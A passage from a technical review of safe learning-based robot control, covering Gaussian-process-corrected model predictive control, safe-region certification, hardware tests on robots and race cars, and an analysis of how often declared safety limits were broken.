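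Experiments that learn a motion model collect data much faster than a search with SafeOpt, which gets one score per trial. A car whose computer reads its state 50 times a second supplies 500 measurements in a ten-second lap. The safety limit, such as the edge of a track, usually applies to the vehicle's position at each moment rather than to a score for the whole trial.

### A physical model with a learned error

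Let x be the vehicle's state (its position, heading and speeds) and u the command. The prediction is

next x = f(x, u) + g(x, u)

where f is the physical model and g is its error, which the GP learns. After each step, the program subtracts the physical model's prediction from the measured state and stores the difference. If the model predicts that a robot will turn at 0.5 rad/s and wheel slip holds it to 0.4 rad/s, the program records an error of −0.1 rad/s for that state and command. Where there are no data, the GP predicts an error of zero with a wide uncertainty. The planner then relies on the physical model alone and leaves a large margin.

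The physical model also reduces what the GP has to learn. Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger (2017), in *Cautious Model Predictive Control using Gaussian Process Regression*, applied the method to miniature race cars. A car's change of position follows from its speed and heading by geometry, so they let the model error affect only the forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. They also assumed the error does not depend on where the car is on the track, which left the GP with five inputs instead of eight.

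An error in the first step of a plan shifts all the later ones, so the planner has to follow the uncertainty through the whole plan. Hewing and colleagues describe each predicted state by its average μ and a covariance matrix Σ, which holds the spread in every direction. From one step to the next,

Σ_next = AΣAᵀ + S

Here A measures how strongly a small deviation now changes the state one step later, and S is the new uncertainty from the GP and from random disturbances. Suppose the state is one-dimensional and each step adds uncertainty with a standard deviation of 1 cm. If deviations neither grow nor shrink (A = 1), the standard deviation after 25 steps is 5 cm. If they grow by 10% per step, it is 24 cm. If a feedback controller shrinks them by 10% per step, it is 2.3 cm.

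The planner then keeps the average prediction inside a tightened limit. For a straight wall at distance b in the direction h,

hᵀμ ≤ b − c√(hᵀΣh)

The square root is the predicted spread towards the wall, and the multiplier c serves as the confidence width. With c = 2 and a spread of 5 cm, the planned path must stay at least 10 cm from the wall.

### One planning cycle

On the miniature cars, the planner repeats the following cycle every 20 milliseconds:

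1. It reads the car's position, heading and speeds.
2. It takes the plan from the previous cycle, which is usually close to the new one, and places ten support points for the GP along it.
3. It computes the predicted spread along the old plan and narrows the track by that amount.
4. It looks for the 30 motor and steering commands, covering 0.6 seconds, that take the car farthest along the track without abrupt changes. The average predicted position must stay on the narrowed track.
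5. It sends the first command to the car and discards the rest, apart from using them as the old plan in the next cycle.

In model predictive control (MPC) with a learned model, the planner can tolerate some inaccuracy late in the plan because it replans many times before the car reaches that part.

### What the approximations do to the guarantee

The exact calculation is far too slow for a 20-millisecond cycle. Hewing and colleagues note that strict bounds on the predicted states exist under certain assumptions, but they are very conservative and slow to compute. They chose faster approximations "at the cost of strict guarantees".

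The formula for Σ propagates uncertainty as if the car's motion were linear near the plan. Tyres behave very nonlinearly when they begin to slide, so the true spread can be lopsided and the margin too small on one side. The formula also treats the GP's errors at successive steps as independent. If the GP's estimate of the grip in a corner is wrong, its errors will probably be in the same direction at every step. In the example above, 25 identical errors would add up to a spread of 25 cm instead of 5 cm.

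The ten support points summarize 325 measurements. They approximate the full GP well only near the old plan, so the prediction is least reliable when the car has to change its plan suddenly, for example after a skid.

The experimenters also loosened the margin by setting its multiplier to 1 and applying the margin only to the first 20 of the 30 steps. With this multiplier, a path that runs along the narrowed limit at a given step has a predicted chance of up to about 16% of crossing the track edge at that step. Replanning corrects most such deviations before they develop, but no theorem establishes how many. The margin is therefore a well-founded rule for where to be careful, but it does not come with a proven probability of staying on the track.

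### Outdoor robots on a taught path

The first long hardware tests used the GP only for accuracy. Ostafew, Schoellig and Barfoot (2014), in *Learning-Based Nonlinear Model Predictive Control to Improve Vision-Based Mobile Robot Path-Tracking*, had robots repeat a path that a person had driven once by remote control. The robots located themselves by using a stereo camera to recognize landmarks from the first drive. A robot that strays too far sees the landmarks from the wrong angle and can no longer tell where it is, so poor tracking is itself a danger.

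The physical model contained only the geometry of a vehicle that moves in the direction it faces. Both a 50 kg four-wheeled robot and a 150 kg six-wheeled robot used this model. The lighter robot drove a 30 m path 20 times at 0.4 m/s, over sand, gravel and slopes of up to 15 degrees. Its largest sideways and heading errors fell by about half in the first five trials and then stayed at that level.

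The heavier robot drove a 60 m loop 20 times, at speeds rising from 0.35 to 1.0 m/s. After each trial, a separate program raised the speed wherever the robot had stayed within 15 cm and 10 degrees of its path and the camera had matched enough landmarks. Learning again reduced the errors by about half. With learning switched off, the robot repeatedly lost its position in the turns at higher speeds.

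Ostafew and colleagues did not yet use the GP's uncertainty in the controller. Safety depended on the speed program, which reacted only after a trial had gone badly in a section. The GP's uncertainty was relevant to safety, because the robot never exceeded 0.7 m/s in the sharp turn at 40 m, and for higher speeds there the GP predicted no error but with wide uncertainty.

In a later test on a 600 kg car-like robot, the camera system reported a sideways jump of about 25 cm that never happened. The program stored the jump as an error of the motion model and learned to steer against it in advance, which pushed the robot off its path. A GP cannot distinguish a faulty sensor from a slippery floor if both produce the same readings.

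### Adding the safety margin

Ostafew and colleagues first accounted for the model's uncertainty in 2015, with a planner that planned for the worst case. The robot drove cautiously in early trials, but engineers could not directly limit how far it might stray. *Robust Constrained Learning-based NMPC enabling reliable mobile robot path tracking* (Ostafew, Schoellig and Barfoot, 2016) added such limits. The planner now chose the speed as well as the steering, and kept the path three standard deviations inside the limits on sideways and heading error.

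They compared three planners that differed only in how they handled the limits. One had no limits, one applied them only to the average prediction, and one used the full margin. A 50 kg robot drove the same course on a smooth concrete floor three times with each planner. In the first trial, the robot exceeded the sideways limit in the turns with both planners that lacked a margin. With the margin, it stayed within the limit, partly by slowing to about 0.5 m/s, half its top speed. By the third trial, the planner with the margin had learned enough to drive much like the one without limits.

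The second comparison used a 900 kg robot on loose ground, at up to 2 m/s. The robot dug ruts as it drove, so the error it was learning kept changing. The planner that applied the limits to the average prediction exceeded them in every trial, while the planner with the margin stayed within them in all ten but drove more slowly. This is good evidence for the margin, because the planners shared the same learned model and differed only in how they applied the limits.

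In a final test, the 900 kg robot drove a 900 m path around a university campus five times, over grass, dirt and pavement and between trees and buildings. It stayed within its limits, and its travel time fell by almost half. By the fifth trial the program had collected more than 25,000 measurements, but it used at most 180 at a time, chosen from nearby parts of the path and similar speeds. This kept the calculation fast enough to produce ten new commands a second.

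The robots measured their tracking errors with the same camera system that steered them, so a fault in that system could have hidden a violation. The errors also stayed well inside the limits, which suggests that the margin was larger than necessary. But the margin's reliability depended on the recent data. Ostafew and colleagues expect their planner to be overconfident on the first snowy drive if it learned the path in summer.

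### Miniature race cars

A race car has less room for caution because a safety margin slows it in every corner. *Cautious NMPC with Gaussian Process Dynamics for Autonomous Miniature Race Cars* (Hewing, Liniger and Zeilinger, 2017) first tested the method in simulation. Hewing, Kabzan and Zeilinger then ran it on real remote-controlled cars.

The cars first drove 20 laps with the physical model alone. The model was not well tuned, so the cars drove erratically and hit the track boundary several times, though not hard. The researchers trained the GP on data from these laps, and the cars then drove another 20 laps with the learned model and the margin.

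| | Physical model only | With GP and margin |
|---|---|---|
| Average lap | 10.32 s | 9.61 s |
| Fastest lap | 9.65 s | 9.27 s |
| Average one-step prediction error | 0.73 | 0.33 |
| Plans ready within 20 ms | 76.3% | 99.8% |

The average lap time improved by almost 7%, and the fastest by 4%. The cars without the GP often reached higher top speeds but braked too late for slow corners. The learned model made the cars much more consistent and removed nearly all the recurring problems with the path they drove.

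The late commands in the last row of the table may also matter for safety. Over 20 laps, the planner without the GP was late for roughly 2,400 of about 10,300 commands, compared with about 20 of 9,600 for the planner with it. Hewing and colleagues explain that without the GP, the car kept ending up somewhere other than predicted, so the planner often had to make large changes to its plan.

The race car paper reports fewer collisions but gives no count for either controller. The second controller had both a better model and a margin, so the race car test, unlike the outdoor tests, did not separate their effects. A planner with the learned model and no margin might have been nearly as safe, or faster and less safe.

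The GP's training data came from laps with collisions, so the method did not protect the cars while they collected it. Collisions hardly matter for a toy car, but with a larger vehicle, someone would have to gather the first data by driving slowly, or start with a wide margin, as the outdoor robots did.

The same paper demonstrates learning from scratch only in simulation, on an underwater vehicle that changes its pitch angle. The program started without real data, added a measurement every half second and kept the latest 30. A planner with a linear model exceeded the pitch limit in both manoeuvres. The learning planner widened its margin before each manoeuvre and stayed within the limit.

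### Larger vehicles, opponents and arms

In 2019 Kabzan, Hewing and colleagues applied the method to the full-size driverless race car of AMZ, a student team in Zurich. This version updated its GP during the drive, keeping 300 measurements and replacing the less informative ones as new data came in. Lap times fell by 10%, somewhat more than on the miniature cars.

Picotti, Mion and colleagues (2023) relied on the GP more heavily in *A Learning-Based Nonlinear Model Predictive Controller for a Real Go-Kart*. They used GPs to model the kart's dynamics as a black box, because an accurate physical model of a real vehicle can require slow, expensive measurements. When a GP models more of the motion, the planner has less physics to rely on where data are missing.

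*A Gaussian Process Model for Opponent Prediction in Autonomous Racing* (Zhu, Busch and colleagues, 2022) trained a GP on an opponent's behaviour in earlier races. The planner used the predicted path and its uncertainty to decide when to overtake. On one-tenth-scale cars driving at around 2.8 m/s, this planner did significantly better than one that assumed the opponent would follow a standard MPC strategy. Unlike a tyre model, the GP can fail if the opponent changes its strategy after seeing the first attempt to overtake.

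In 2019, Carron and colleagues used the structure on a compliant six-joint robot arm, for accuracy rather than safety. They combined a GP trained on earlier data with a filter that estimates the remaining error while the arm moves. The filter removes lasting offsets that the GP alone would leave if the arm's load had changed since training.

The margin can also come from something other than a GP. In *Leveraging experience for robust, adaptive nonlinear MPC on computationally constrained systems*, Desaraju, Spitzer and colleagues (2018) tested a planner that adapts its limits as uncertainty changes. They ran it on a small quadrotor making aggressive manoeuvres in wind, a wheeled robot and a six-rotor drone.

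### Certifying a region of states

The planners above check one plan at a time, and each plan covers between a fraction of a second and a few seconds. A plan can be safe for its whole length and still end in a state from which a crash is unavoidable. *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (Fisac, Akametalu and colleagues, 2017) instead computed in advance every state from which a quadrotor can stay safe indefinitely.

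They considered only vertical flight, so the state consists of height and vertical speed. A separate on-board controller kept the drone level. The vertical acceleration is

k_T u + k₀ − 9.8 + d

in m/s², where u is the thrust command between 0 and 1, k_T and k₀ are constants measured on the ground, and d is an unknown disturbance that may depend on the state. The drone must stay between the floor and a ceiling at 2.8 m.

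The calculation treats safety as a game between two players. One controls the thrust and tries to avoid the limits, while the other picks the worst disturbance within a given range. The value V(x) is the smallest distance to a limit when both play perfectly from state x. All states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the safe region. Any learning program may control the drone inside this region, and a safety controller takes over at its edge.

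For example, suppose full thrust can slow a fall by 5 m/s² without a disturbance. A drone falling at 2 m/s then needs 0.40 m to stop. If the disturbance can be as large as 1.5 m/s² downwards, the drone needs 0.57 m, so the safety controller must take over at that height. A wider range for the disturbance makes the region smaller, while too narrow a range lets the drone fall too far.

Fisac and colleagues estimated this range with the GP, using its 95% interval for d at each state. Computing a new safe region from a new range took about two seconds, too long to react to a sudden change, so they added a check between updates. The program continually computes the probability, given the latest data, that the disturbance at the current state still lies within the old range. If this probability drops below a threshold, the safety controller takes over, even in the middle of the safe region.

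If new measurements move the GP's average for d by one standard deviation and leave its uncertainty unchanged, the probability falls from 95% to 83%. A shift of two standard deviations lowers it to 48%.

This check gives a weaker guarantee than the original calculation because it covers only the drone's present state. Testing a whole boundary of states together would give a stronger guarantee, but current numerical methods could handle only about 25 points at once.

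### When the safety controller took over

The first of three flights used a fixed disturbance range of ±1.5 m/s² and no GP. The learning program started in mid-air with all its gains at zero, and the drone went into free fall. At the edge of the safe region, the safety controller applied full thrust and brought the drone to a hover just above the ground. Control then switched rapidly between the two controllers for a while, which slowed the learning because the program had no data on what its overridden commands would have done. After about 40 seconds the drone climbed under the program's control, and after 60 it was roughly following its target, which alternated between heights of 1.5 m and 0.1 m. From then on, the safety controller stepped in only during the steep descents. The drone did not crash at any point in the flight.

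The second flight started with hand-tuned gains and the same range, but the GP updated the range. After ten seconds of data the new safe region was too large, because the GP underestimated the uncertainty in conditions with little data. As the drone descended, the measured disturbances came close to the edge of the predicted range. The check then triggered the safety controller several times, which kept the drone away from the ground. With 20 seconds of data the GP produced a smaller region, and the check did not intervene again.

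This is an unusually clear hardware example of a GP's bounds being too narrow. The drone stayed safe because a second test compared the bounds with new measurements in flight and a safety controller was ready.

In the third test, Fisac and colleagues flew a lighter quadrotor and switched on a fan about 45 seconds into the flight. The fan stood on the ground and pointed slightly upwards, so the drone met more wind as it descended. The allowed range of ±2 m/s² was ample for normal flight. The drone repeatedly hit the ground without the check, but when the check was on, the safety controller took over as the drone entered the disturbed air, and the drone avoided that area for the rest of the flight.

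The difference is large, but it comes from one flight of each kind. The test also shows that a safety controller can fail even when it follows its calculation correctly. The version without the check still had a safety controller, but it hit the floor because the wind was outside the assumed range.

The main obstacle to wider use is the number of state variables, as with GoSafe's map of safe states. Fully describing a quadrotor's position, tilt and motion takes twelve variables, far too many for a grid. Fisac and colleagues point to methods that split such problems into smaller ones, but their flight experiments covered only vertical motion.

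### Barrier certificates in simulation

A barrier certificate avoids some of this computation. An engineer chooses a function h(x) that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. The vehicle never crosses the edge if h falls no faster than the rate γh, where γ is a constant. If γ is 1 per second, h may fall by at most 0.5 per second when it is 0.5, and by at most 0.1 per second when it is 0.1. Safe extremum seeking followed the same rule at the LANSCE accelerator.

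Wang, Theodorou and Egerstedt (2017), in *Safe Learning of Quadrotor Dynamics Using Barrier Certificates*, combined this rule with a GP for the unknown part of the drone's motion:

predicted rate of change of h − k|∇h|σ ≥ −γh

Here ∇h is the slope of h, σ is the GP's standard deviation and k is the confidence width. At every moment, a program picks the command that satisfies the rule and is closest to the learning controller's command. The program therefore makes small corrections throughout the flight, whereas the quadrotor with the computed safe region handed over control completely.

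The method's only tests were in simulation. The simulated drone weighed 1.4 times as much as in its model and flew in a constant wind. It moved up and down inside an egg-shaped region and learned how fast it could safely go. The certified speed at the centre of the region rose from about 0.4 to 1.3 m/s, and the drone never left the certified region.

With k = 2, the GP's interval has about a 95% probability of holding at any one state, but the safety argument requires it to hold at all the states checked. The same limitation applies to SafeOpt with a constant confidence width.

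The rule can also fail at the start, when the GP is so uncertain that no command passes. The 2023 paper *Safe Online Dynamics Learning with Initially Unknown Models and Infeasible Safety Certificates* addresses this case and tests its solution in simulation, on a car's cruise control and a quadrotor near the ground.

### Tuning the planner, and tests up to 2026

Safe Bayesian optimization can tune a planner's settings, such as the weights on competing aims, between laps. Puigjaner, Prajapat and colleagues did this in 2025 with COAT-MPC. Every trial had to perform better than a chosen threshold, and the search expanded its safe set only towards promising settings, as GoOSE does. In simulation and on a miniature racing platform, COAT-MPC missed the threshold less often than the alternatives.

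Falling below that threshold means a slow lap but not necessarily a crash, so the threshold is similar to the minimum pulse energy at SwissFEL. The planner's limits give some protection against badly chosen weights, as on the two-axis stage. Other researchers have used safe search to approach the handling limit of a full-size race car, where a wrong step can cause a skid.

COAT-MPC is proven to find the best settings it can safely reach. Planners with a comparable proof for exploring an unknown area have mostly run in simulation. Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues proved in 2024 that their planner, SageMPC, stays safe with high probability and explores enough within a limited time, and they demonstrated it with a simulated car. Such proofs need error bounds that are valid for the whole plan, which Hewing and colleagues gave up in order to plan every 20 milliseconds.

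*From Data to Safe Mobile Robot Navigation* (2025) estimates bounds on the model error and sensor noise from data, without a GP. It then builds a planner that is proved to remain safe, and to always find another plan, as long as those bounds hold. The whole procedure took less than two hours for a simulated drone whose physical model was deliberately wrong. The drone broke no limits, but a simulator cannot produce disturbances that nobody programmed into it, like the fan in the real quadrotor experiment.

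Research on racing with GP-corrected models continues without such proofs. *Learning-based model predictive control with moving horizon state estimation for autonomous racing* (2025) reports better tracking on two simulated circuits and leaves tests on a real car to future work. *MAP2* (2026) also combines MPC with a GP that learns the remaining model error.

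## How often safety limits were broken

Safe exploration methods have broken their declared safety limits on several real machines, including a full-size race car. Most papers either report no violations or don't give a count, and the results with no violations come from too few runs to confirm a small failure probability.

### A race car near its handling limit

*Robust and data-driven control for autonomous racing* (Wischnewski, 2023) describes a test with DevBot 2.0, a self-driving electric race car that can reach about 220 km/h. Wischnewski, Johannes Betz and Boris Lohmann used SafeOpt at the Monteblanco circuit in Spain to find how hard the car could brake and corner without sliding.

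The car's planner calculates a speed for every point on a fixed racing line, given the largest accelerations it may use. SafeOpt tuned a single factor that scales these accelerations. At a factor of 0.9, the car uses up to 90% of the assumed maximum. After each lap, the program recorded the worst value of three safety measures:

- the difference in slip angle between the front and rear axles, with a limit of 0.06 radians (3.4 degrees);
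- the slip of any wheel, meaning how far its speed differs from the car's, with a limit of 10%;
- the distance from the racing line, with a limit of 0.7 m.

A separate GP modelled each measure. Manual driving had shown that realistic factors range around 1.0, so the team treated lower factors as uncritical. Instead of predicting zero everywhere before the first lap, each GP started from the curve

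predicted value = limit × exp(5.5(θ − 1))

where θ is the factor. The curve reaches the limit at θ = 1.0 and three times the limit at 1.2. With the published settings and a confidence width of 3, the three GPs together classify every factor up to about 0.90 as safe before the car has driven a single lap.

The real car did not follow the curve, and SafeOpt tried an unreported number of unsafe factors during its 14 laps. The search settled on 0.83, while manual tuning gave 0.9. The lower factor makes the car about 4% slower in corners where grip limits its speed. The violations did no harm, and the safety driver noticed no instability, nor did the measurements show any. The team concluded that the 10% limit on wheel slip was probably too strict for this car.

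Stenger and colleagues attribute the violations to wrong GP hyperparameters, which usually means settings such as the lengthscale, but the original paper attributes them to the starting curve. The difference matters because engineers usually respond to a violation by shortening the lengthscale, which could have made things worse here. With a shorter lengthscale, a bad lap at one factor has less effect on the GP's prediction for the next factor, and the prediction returns sooner to the starting curve, where both factors count as safe.

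The paper reports no second run with a corrected curve. On the accelerators, Kirschner and colleagues scaled the loss signals so that every untested setting counted as unsafe until nearby measurements showed it was safe. With the same choice on the race car, the search would have had to start from a slow lap and speed up gradually, which would have taken more laps.

The team did guard against variation between laps, which can come from wind or dirt on the track. A GP's uncertainty about the average shrinks as laps accumulate, but this variation does not. They therefore tightened each limit:

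limit used = true limit − p × σ_R

Here σ_R is the standard deviation between identical laps and p is the number of standard deviations to allow for. If σ_R is 0.5 percentage points of wheel slip and p is 2, a true limit of 10% becomes 9%. This margin allows for scatter around a correct prediction, but not for a prediction shifted by a wrong starting curve.

SafeOpt also learns only at the end of a lap. Wischnewski points out that a human driver who barely got through the first corner would slow down at once, while the program finishes the lap at the same factor.

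### The record across machines

The table collects the main hardware tests. "Some" means that the paper mentions violations without giving a number.

| Machine and search | Settings | Trials | Declared limit | Violations | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR.Drone, linear controller | 2 | 30 | Score close to the seed's | 0 | None |
| AR.Drone, nonlinear controller | 2 | Aborted | Tracking error only | Not reported | Crash |
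| AR.Drone, particle swarms | 2 | 187 | Circle error of 22 cm | Some | Limit passed |
| Crazyflie, event-triggered, weakened controller | 4 | 20 per run | Score relative to factory gains | Not reported | No crash |
| SwissFEL, SafeLineBO | 24 | At least 600 | Minimum pulse energy | 0 | None |
| HIPA at full current, safe LineBO | 16 | 110, plus two complete runs | 224 signals merged into one | At least 1 | Interlock |
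| Rotational drive, GoOSE | 3 | About 200 | Vibration, tracking error | 0 | None |
| Linear axis, RAGoOSE | 4 | 200 | Vibration | 0 | None |
| Linear axis, GoOSE and grid-free SafeOpt | 4 | 100 each | Vibration | Not reported | Not reported |
| Semiconductor axis, simplified GoOSE | 4 | 300 | Vibration | Not reported | Not reported |
| Car fuel system, safe active learning | 2 | 50 | Rail pressure | 1 | Limit passed |
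| Gallium-oxide diode, fixed limit | 2 | 100 | Current ratio | 1 | Probably a faulty reading |
| Gallium-oxide diode, falling limit | 2 | 100 | Current ratio | 9 | Limit passed |
| Furuta pendulum, GoSafe | 2 | Over 120 per run | Angles of 90° | 0 | None |
| Furuta pendulum, sampled functions | 2 | 20 | Pole 45°, arm 90° | 0 | None |
| Franka arm, GoSafeOpt | 3 | 150 | Distance to a wall | 0 | None |
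| Unitree Go1, GoSafeOpt | 6 | About 300 | Worst tracking error | 0 | None |
| Cassie, limit from simulation | 6 | 30 | Region of stable gaits | Not reported | No extreme instability |
| DevBot 2.0, SafeOpt | 1 | 14 laps | Slip angles, wheel slip, path error | Some | Limit passed |
| 900 kg robot, planner with margin | – | 10 drives | Path error | 0 | None |
| Miniature race cars, planner with margin | – | 20 laps | Track boundary | Not reported | Not reported |

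Nine of the 21 tests had no violations, four had at least one countable violation, and the other eight have no available count. There were two violations in about 1,050 trials (0.2%) across the tuning and measurement tests that had a fixed limit, a definite number of trials and an exact violation count. Including the diode test with the falling limit raises the rate to about 1%.

Both figures probably underestimate how often safe search breaks limits in general, because they leave out tests without a count. Those tests include the drone crash, the particle-swarm flights and the race car, all of which went wrong in some way. The sum also combines violations of strict and loose limits, from a drone scoring barely below the seed to a pendulum falling to horizontal.

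Berkenkamp and colleagues state the theorem for the true value of the safety function, whereas Stenger and colleagues define safe Bayesian optimization by the noisy measurement. If a setting's true value is one noise standard deviation inside the limit, about 16% of its readings will still fall outside. Two researchers could therefore count different numbers of violations in the same run.

### What a clean run can show

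If each of n independent trials has the same probability p of a violation, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a safety limit is never broken in n trials, the 95% upper bound on the probability of a violation per trial is close to 3/n when n is more than about 20. The bound is 9.5% for 30 trials and 1.0% for 300. It takes about 130 such trials to rule out a 2.3% risk, which is the risk allowed at the edge of the safe set by a confidence width of 2 standard deviations.

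The theorem's δ covers a whole run, so a test of δ has to count runs.

| Clean test | Trials | Upper bound per trial | Runs | Upper bound per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AR.Drone, linear controller | 30 | 9.5% | 1 | 95% |
| Linear axis, RAGoOSE | 200 | 1.5% | 2 | 78% |
| Franka arm, GoSafeOpt | 150 | 2.0% | 3 | 63% |
| Unitree Go1, GoSafeOpt | About 300 | 1.0% | 6 | 39% |

The Go1 figure assumes three searches for each of two gaits. To show with 95% confidence that δ is at most 5%, researchers would need 59 runs in a row without a violation. None of the tests comes near that number, so their results are consistent with a δ of 5% or a much higher one.

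Even the bounds per trial are too optimistic, because trials within a run share the same machine, seed and kernel and so are not independent. Suppose a kernel causes no violations on four machines out of five but causes violations in every run on the fifth. A researcher with one machine has an 80% chance of seeing no violations, whether the run has 30 trials or 300.

The risk also varies within a run. Wang and colleagues, who tuned the six gains of an electric motor, write that threshold violations occur mainly while the search is expanding its safe set. Later trials mostly refine settings well inside that set, so they add to the count of clean trials but hardly test the limit. If only ten of 30 clean trials were near the edge, the upper bound on the violation rate for those ten is 26%.

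Some methods guarantee that violations stay within a tolerable rate, rather than that none occur. The algorithm in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction* (2023) met every target rate it was given, while SafeOpt, whose target was zero, had violations in the same comparison. A guaranteed rate per trial is easier to check on hardware because each trial adds evidence.

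### Why the limits failed

Papers that explain their safety violations attribute them to a particular assumption or measurement, never to the small failure probability that the theorem allows.

The limit on tracking error did not cover the hazard that caused the quadrotor crash. A larger confidence width would have slowed the search without preventing the crash, so the experimenters had to add a second limit.

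A lengthscale that was too long probably explains the violations in the particle-swarm flights. The race car's starting curve is a similar error, but in the function's expected level rather than its smoothness. More caution helps with such errors. Wang and colleagues list a larger confidence width, a shorter lengthscale and a stricter threshold as remedies, and warn that each usually requires more trials.

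Noise is harder to identify as a cause. The clearest hardware case is the single unsafe reading in the diode's first 100 trials, which was probably a measurement error. At HIPA, noise is one of two suspected causes of the interlock that occurred under the safe method.

According to Wischnewski, a standard Gaussian process (GP) given enough measurements will estimate the remaining scatter as the noise level the engineer entered at the start. If the real scatter is twice as large, more data will not correct the estimate, and the model will be overconfident. Wischnewski later replaced the GP with a method that measures how many data points fall inside its predicted range and adjusts the range until it covers 90% of them. This method needs several thousand data points, which a car's sensors provide in 30 to 60 seconds. A search that produces only one score per lap cannot provide that many.

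Accurate data can become dangerous to rely on after the machine changes, as in plain SafeOpt's crashes on the Crazyflie with a weakened attitude controller. More caution before the change would have helped little, because the data were accurate when the program collected them.

The nine violations in the diode's second hundred trials provide little evidence about SafeOpt's standard test, because the program had loosened that test. They show that a program can break safety limits when it has to choose a next trial even though its model finds none that is safe.

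### The same machines without a safe set

On the Furuta pendulum, GoSafe ran more than 120 trials without a failure, while constrained Bayesian optimization failed in 17 of 46 trials (37%). At that rate, the chance of even 30 trials in a row without a failure would be about one in a million. The two searches used different lengthscales and explored differently, but the difference in failure rates is too large to be due to luck.

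In the comparisons at HIPA with five magnets, at SwissFEL and with the 900 kg robot on loose ground, the safe version avoided failures that occurred without a safe set or a margin. No such hardware comparison exists for the first AR.Drone test or the Go1, so their clean records are harder to interpret.

A safe search method can break safety limits more often than constrained optimization. SafeOpt did so in simulations for *Safety-Aware Cascade Controller Tuning Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization* when it adjusted its GP settings during the search. The best controller gains lay far from the limit, so constrained optimization did not need to search near it, while SafeOpt tests the edge of its safe set by design. Fixing the GP settings reduced the violations but slowed the search. The researchers chose constrained optimization with extra safety measures for the real axis.

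A count of violations also needs a measure of progress, because a program that repeated its initial safe setting 300 times would have no violations. On the Franka arm, SafeOpt and GoSafeOpt both had zero violations, but their final settings differed considerably in quality.

### How papers report failures

Published results may understate how often safety limits are broken. Most hardware tests consist of one to three runs. Some papers describe failures without counting them. The performance curves for the Crazyflie leave out the runs that crashed. On a machine with an interlock, the worst readings may be missing from the data.

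The review by Stenger and colleagues ends with a ten-point checklist for comparing algorithms, which includes the number of repetitions, all GP settings and a statistical test. They recommend reporting the median and interquartile range because a few very bad runs can distort an average. However, the median hides these runs, which matter most for safety.

The checklist is for ordinary Bayesian optimization and has no entry for safety violations. Elsewhere, the review says only that their number "can be informative" when a task has safety limits. The checklist does include examining how the machine moved as well as its score. On the quadrotor, this might have revealed growing oscillation while the tracking error still looked good.

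A fair comparison can take many repetitions. In an example from the review, Stenger and colleagues tested three versions of Bayesian optimization on a simulated cart balancing a pole, with 20 runs of 40 trials each. The median final costs were 4,310, 4,321 and 4,357, and the differences were not statistically significant. The best version was significantly better than trial points spread evenly over the range, which ended at 4,647. If 20 runs are too few to distinguish three similar methods by cost, two or three hardware runs will rarely be enough to distinguish two safe methods by their violations, which are infrequent.

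The same researchers have published TuneControl, a set of 34 test tasks based on the cart and pole and on connected water tanks, and have invited others to add more. Different groups could use it to test their methods against the same limits. Because the tasks run in software, researchers could also repeat a search hundreds of times to estimate the failure probability per run, which no hardware test has yet measured with any precision. The estimate would still depend on how well the simulation reproduces the friction, wear and sensor faults of a real machine.

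## Where the model's assumptions came from

Several of the violations in the previous section began with a setting chosen before the first trial, such as a lengthscale or the race car's starting curve. The safety theorem assumes that the kernel, lengthscale and noise level are correct and determines only the confidence width, but in the hardware experiments researchers usually chose the width as well.

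### The width that the theorem requires

Berkenkamp and colleagues give the width as

β = B + 4s√(γ + 1 + ln(1/δ))

where B is the bound on the function's norm, s the standard deviation of the noise and δ the allowed probability of failure over the whole run. The term γ measures the most that the GP could have learned from that many trials. It is hard to compute, so Fiedler and colleagues use a formula that depends only on the trials the machine has actually run. For s below 1 it is

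β = B + (R/s)√(ln det(I + K/s²) + 2 ln(1/δ))

Here R is the size of the real noise, and s is the standard deviation that the engineer entered into the GP. K holds the kernel values between past trials, and the determinant (det) grows as the trials add information.

The two formulas scale the noise differently. The first comes from a theorem for GPs whose noise variance is at least 1, so an engineer who uses s = 0.1 in both the GP and the formula gets a smaller noise term than the theorem supports. In the second formula, R/s equals 1 whenever the engineer enters the right noise level. Quieter sensors tighten the predictions by reducing σ, but they don't reduce β.

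For the first AR.Drone experiment, for example, Berkenkamp and colleagues set the GP's prior standard deviation (κ) to 5% of the first controller's performance and the noise to 10%. Suppose that the noise setting was right, that δ is 5%, and that the best controller lies above the safety limit by 20% of the first controller's performance. A function cannot exceed κ times its norm, so the norm is at least 20/5 = 4. The square-root term is 2.4 before the first flight and at most 3.6 after 30 flights. With B = 4, the smallest possible value, the theorem requires a width of 6.4 at the start and up to 7.6 at the end.

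The experiment used a value of 2. At δ = 5%, the noise term in the formula is already larger than 2, so the formula would give a value above 2 even for a function with a norm of zero.

### The widths that researchers used

The table shows some constants that researchers have used instead of the computed width. Its last two columns assume that the GP is accurate and the trials are independent.

| Width | Used for | Risk of a trial exactly on the predicted border | Chance that 30 such trials are all safe |
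|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | SwissFEL and HIPA accelerators | 16% | 0.6% |
| 2 | AR.Drone | 2.3% | 50% |
| 3 | Furuta pendulum with GoSafe, rotational drive, DevBot race car | 0.13% | 96% |
| 4 | GoSafeOpt | 0.003% | 99.9% |

The hardware results don't follow this order. The AR.Drone had no violations at a width of 2 standard deviations, while the race car broke its limits at a width of 3. The car's starting curve was wrong, and the extra standard deviation was not enough to make up for it.

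In the low-intensity tests at HIPA, Kirschner and colleagues used a safety margin of 0.1, which partly made up for the narrow confidence bounds. If the GP's standard deviation at a setting is 0.05, this margin adds two standard deviations and cuts the risk of a safety violation from 16% to 0.13%. If the standard deviation is 0.5, the margin adds only 0.2 standard deviations and the risk is still 12%. A fixed margin therefore protects best near settings where the machine already has data, because the GP's standard deviation is smaller there.

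Most trials also lie well inside the border. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022) measured this effect at width 2. They drew 100 random functions from the same GP that the search used as its model, and ran several methods for 100 trials on each function. Each method had between one and five unsafe trials in 10,000 (0.01% to 0.05%), whereas a risk of 2.3% would give 230.

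This is the best possible case, because the model was correct by construction. The GP's percentages are averages over all the functions that are plausible under the model, but an engineer has one machine with one function. If that function is much steeper than the kernel makes likely, the risk may be far higher in every run, and repeating the search does not average it out.

### Kernels set by hand

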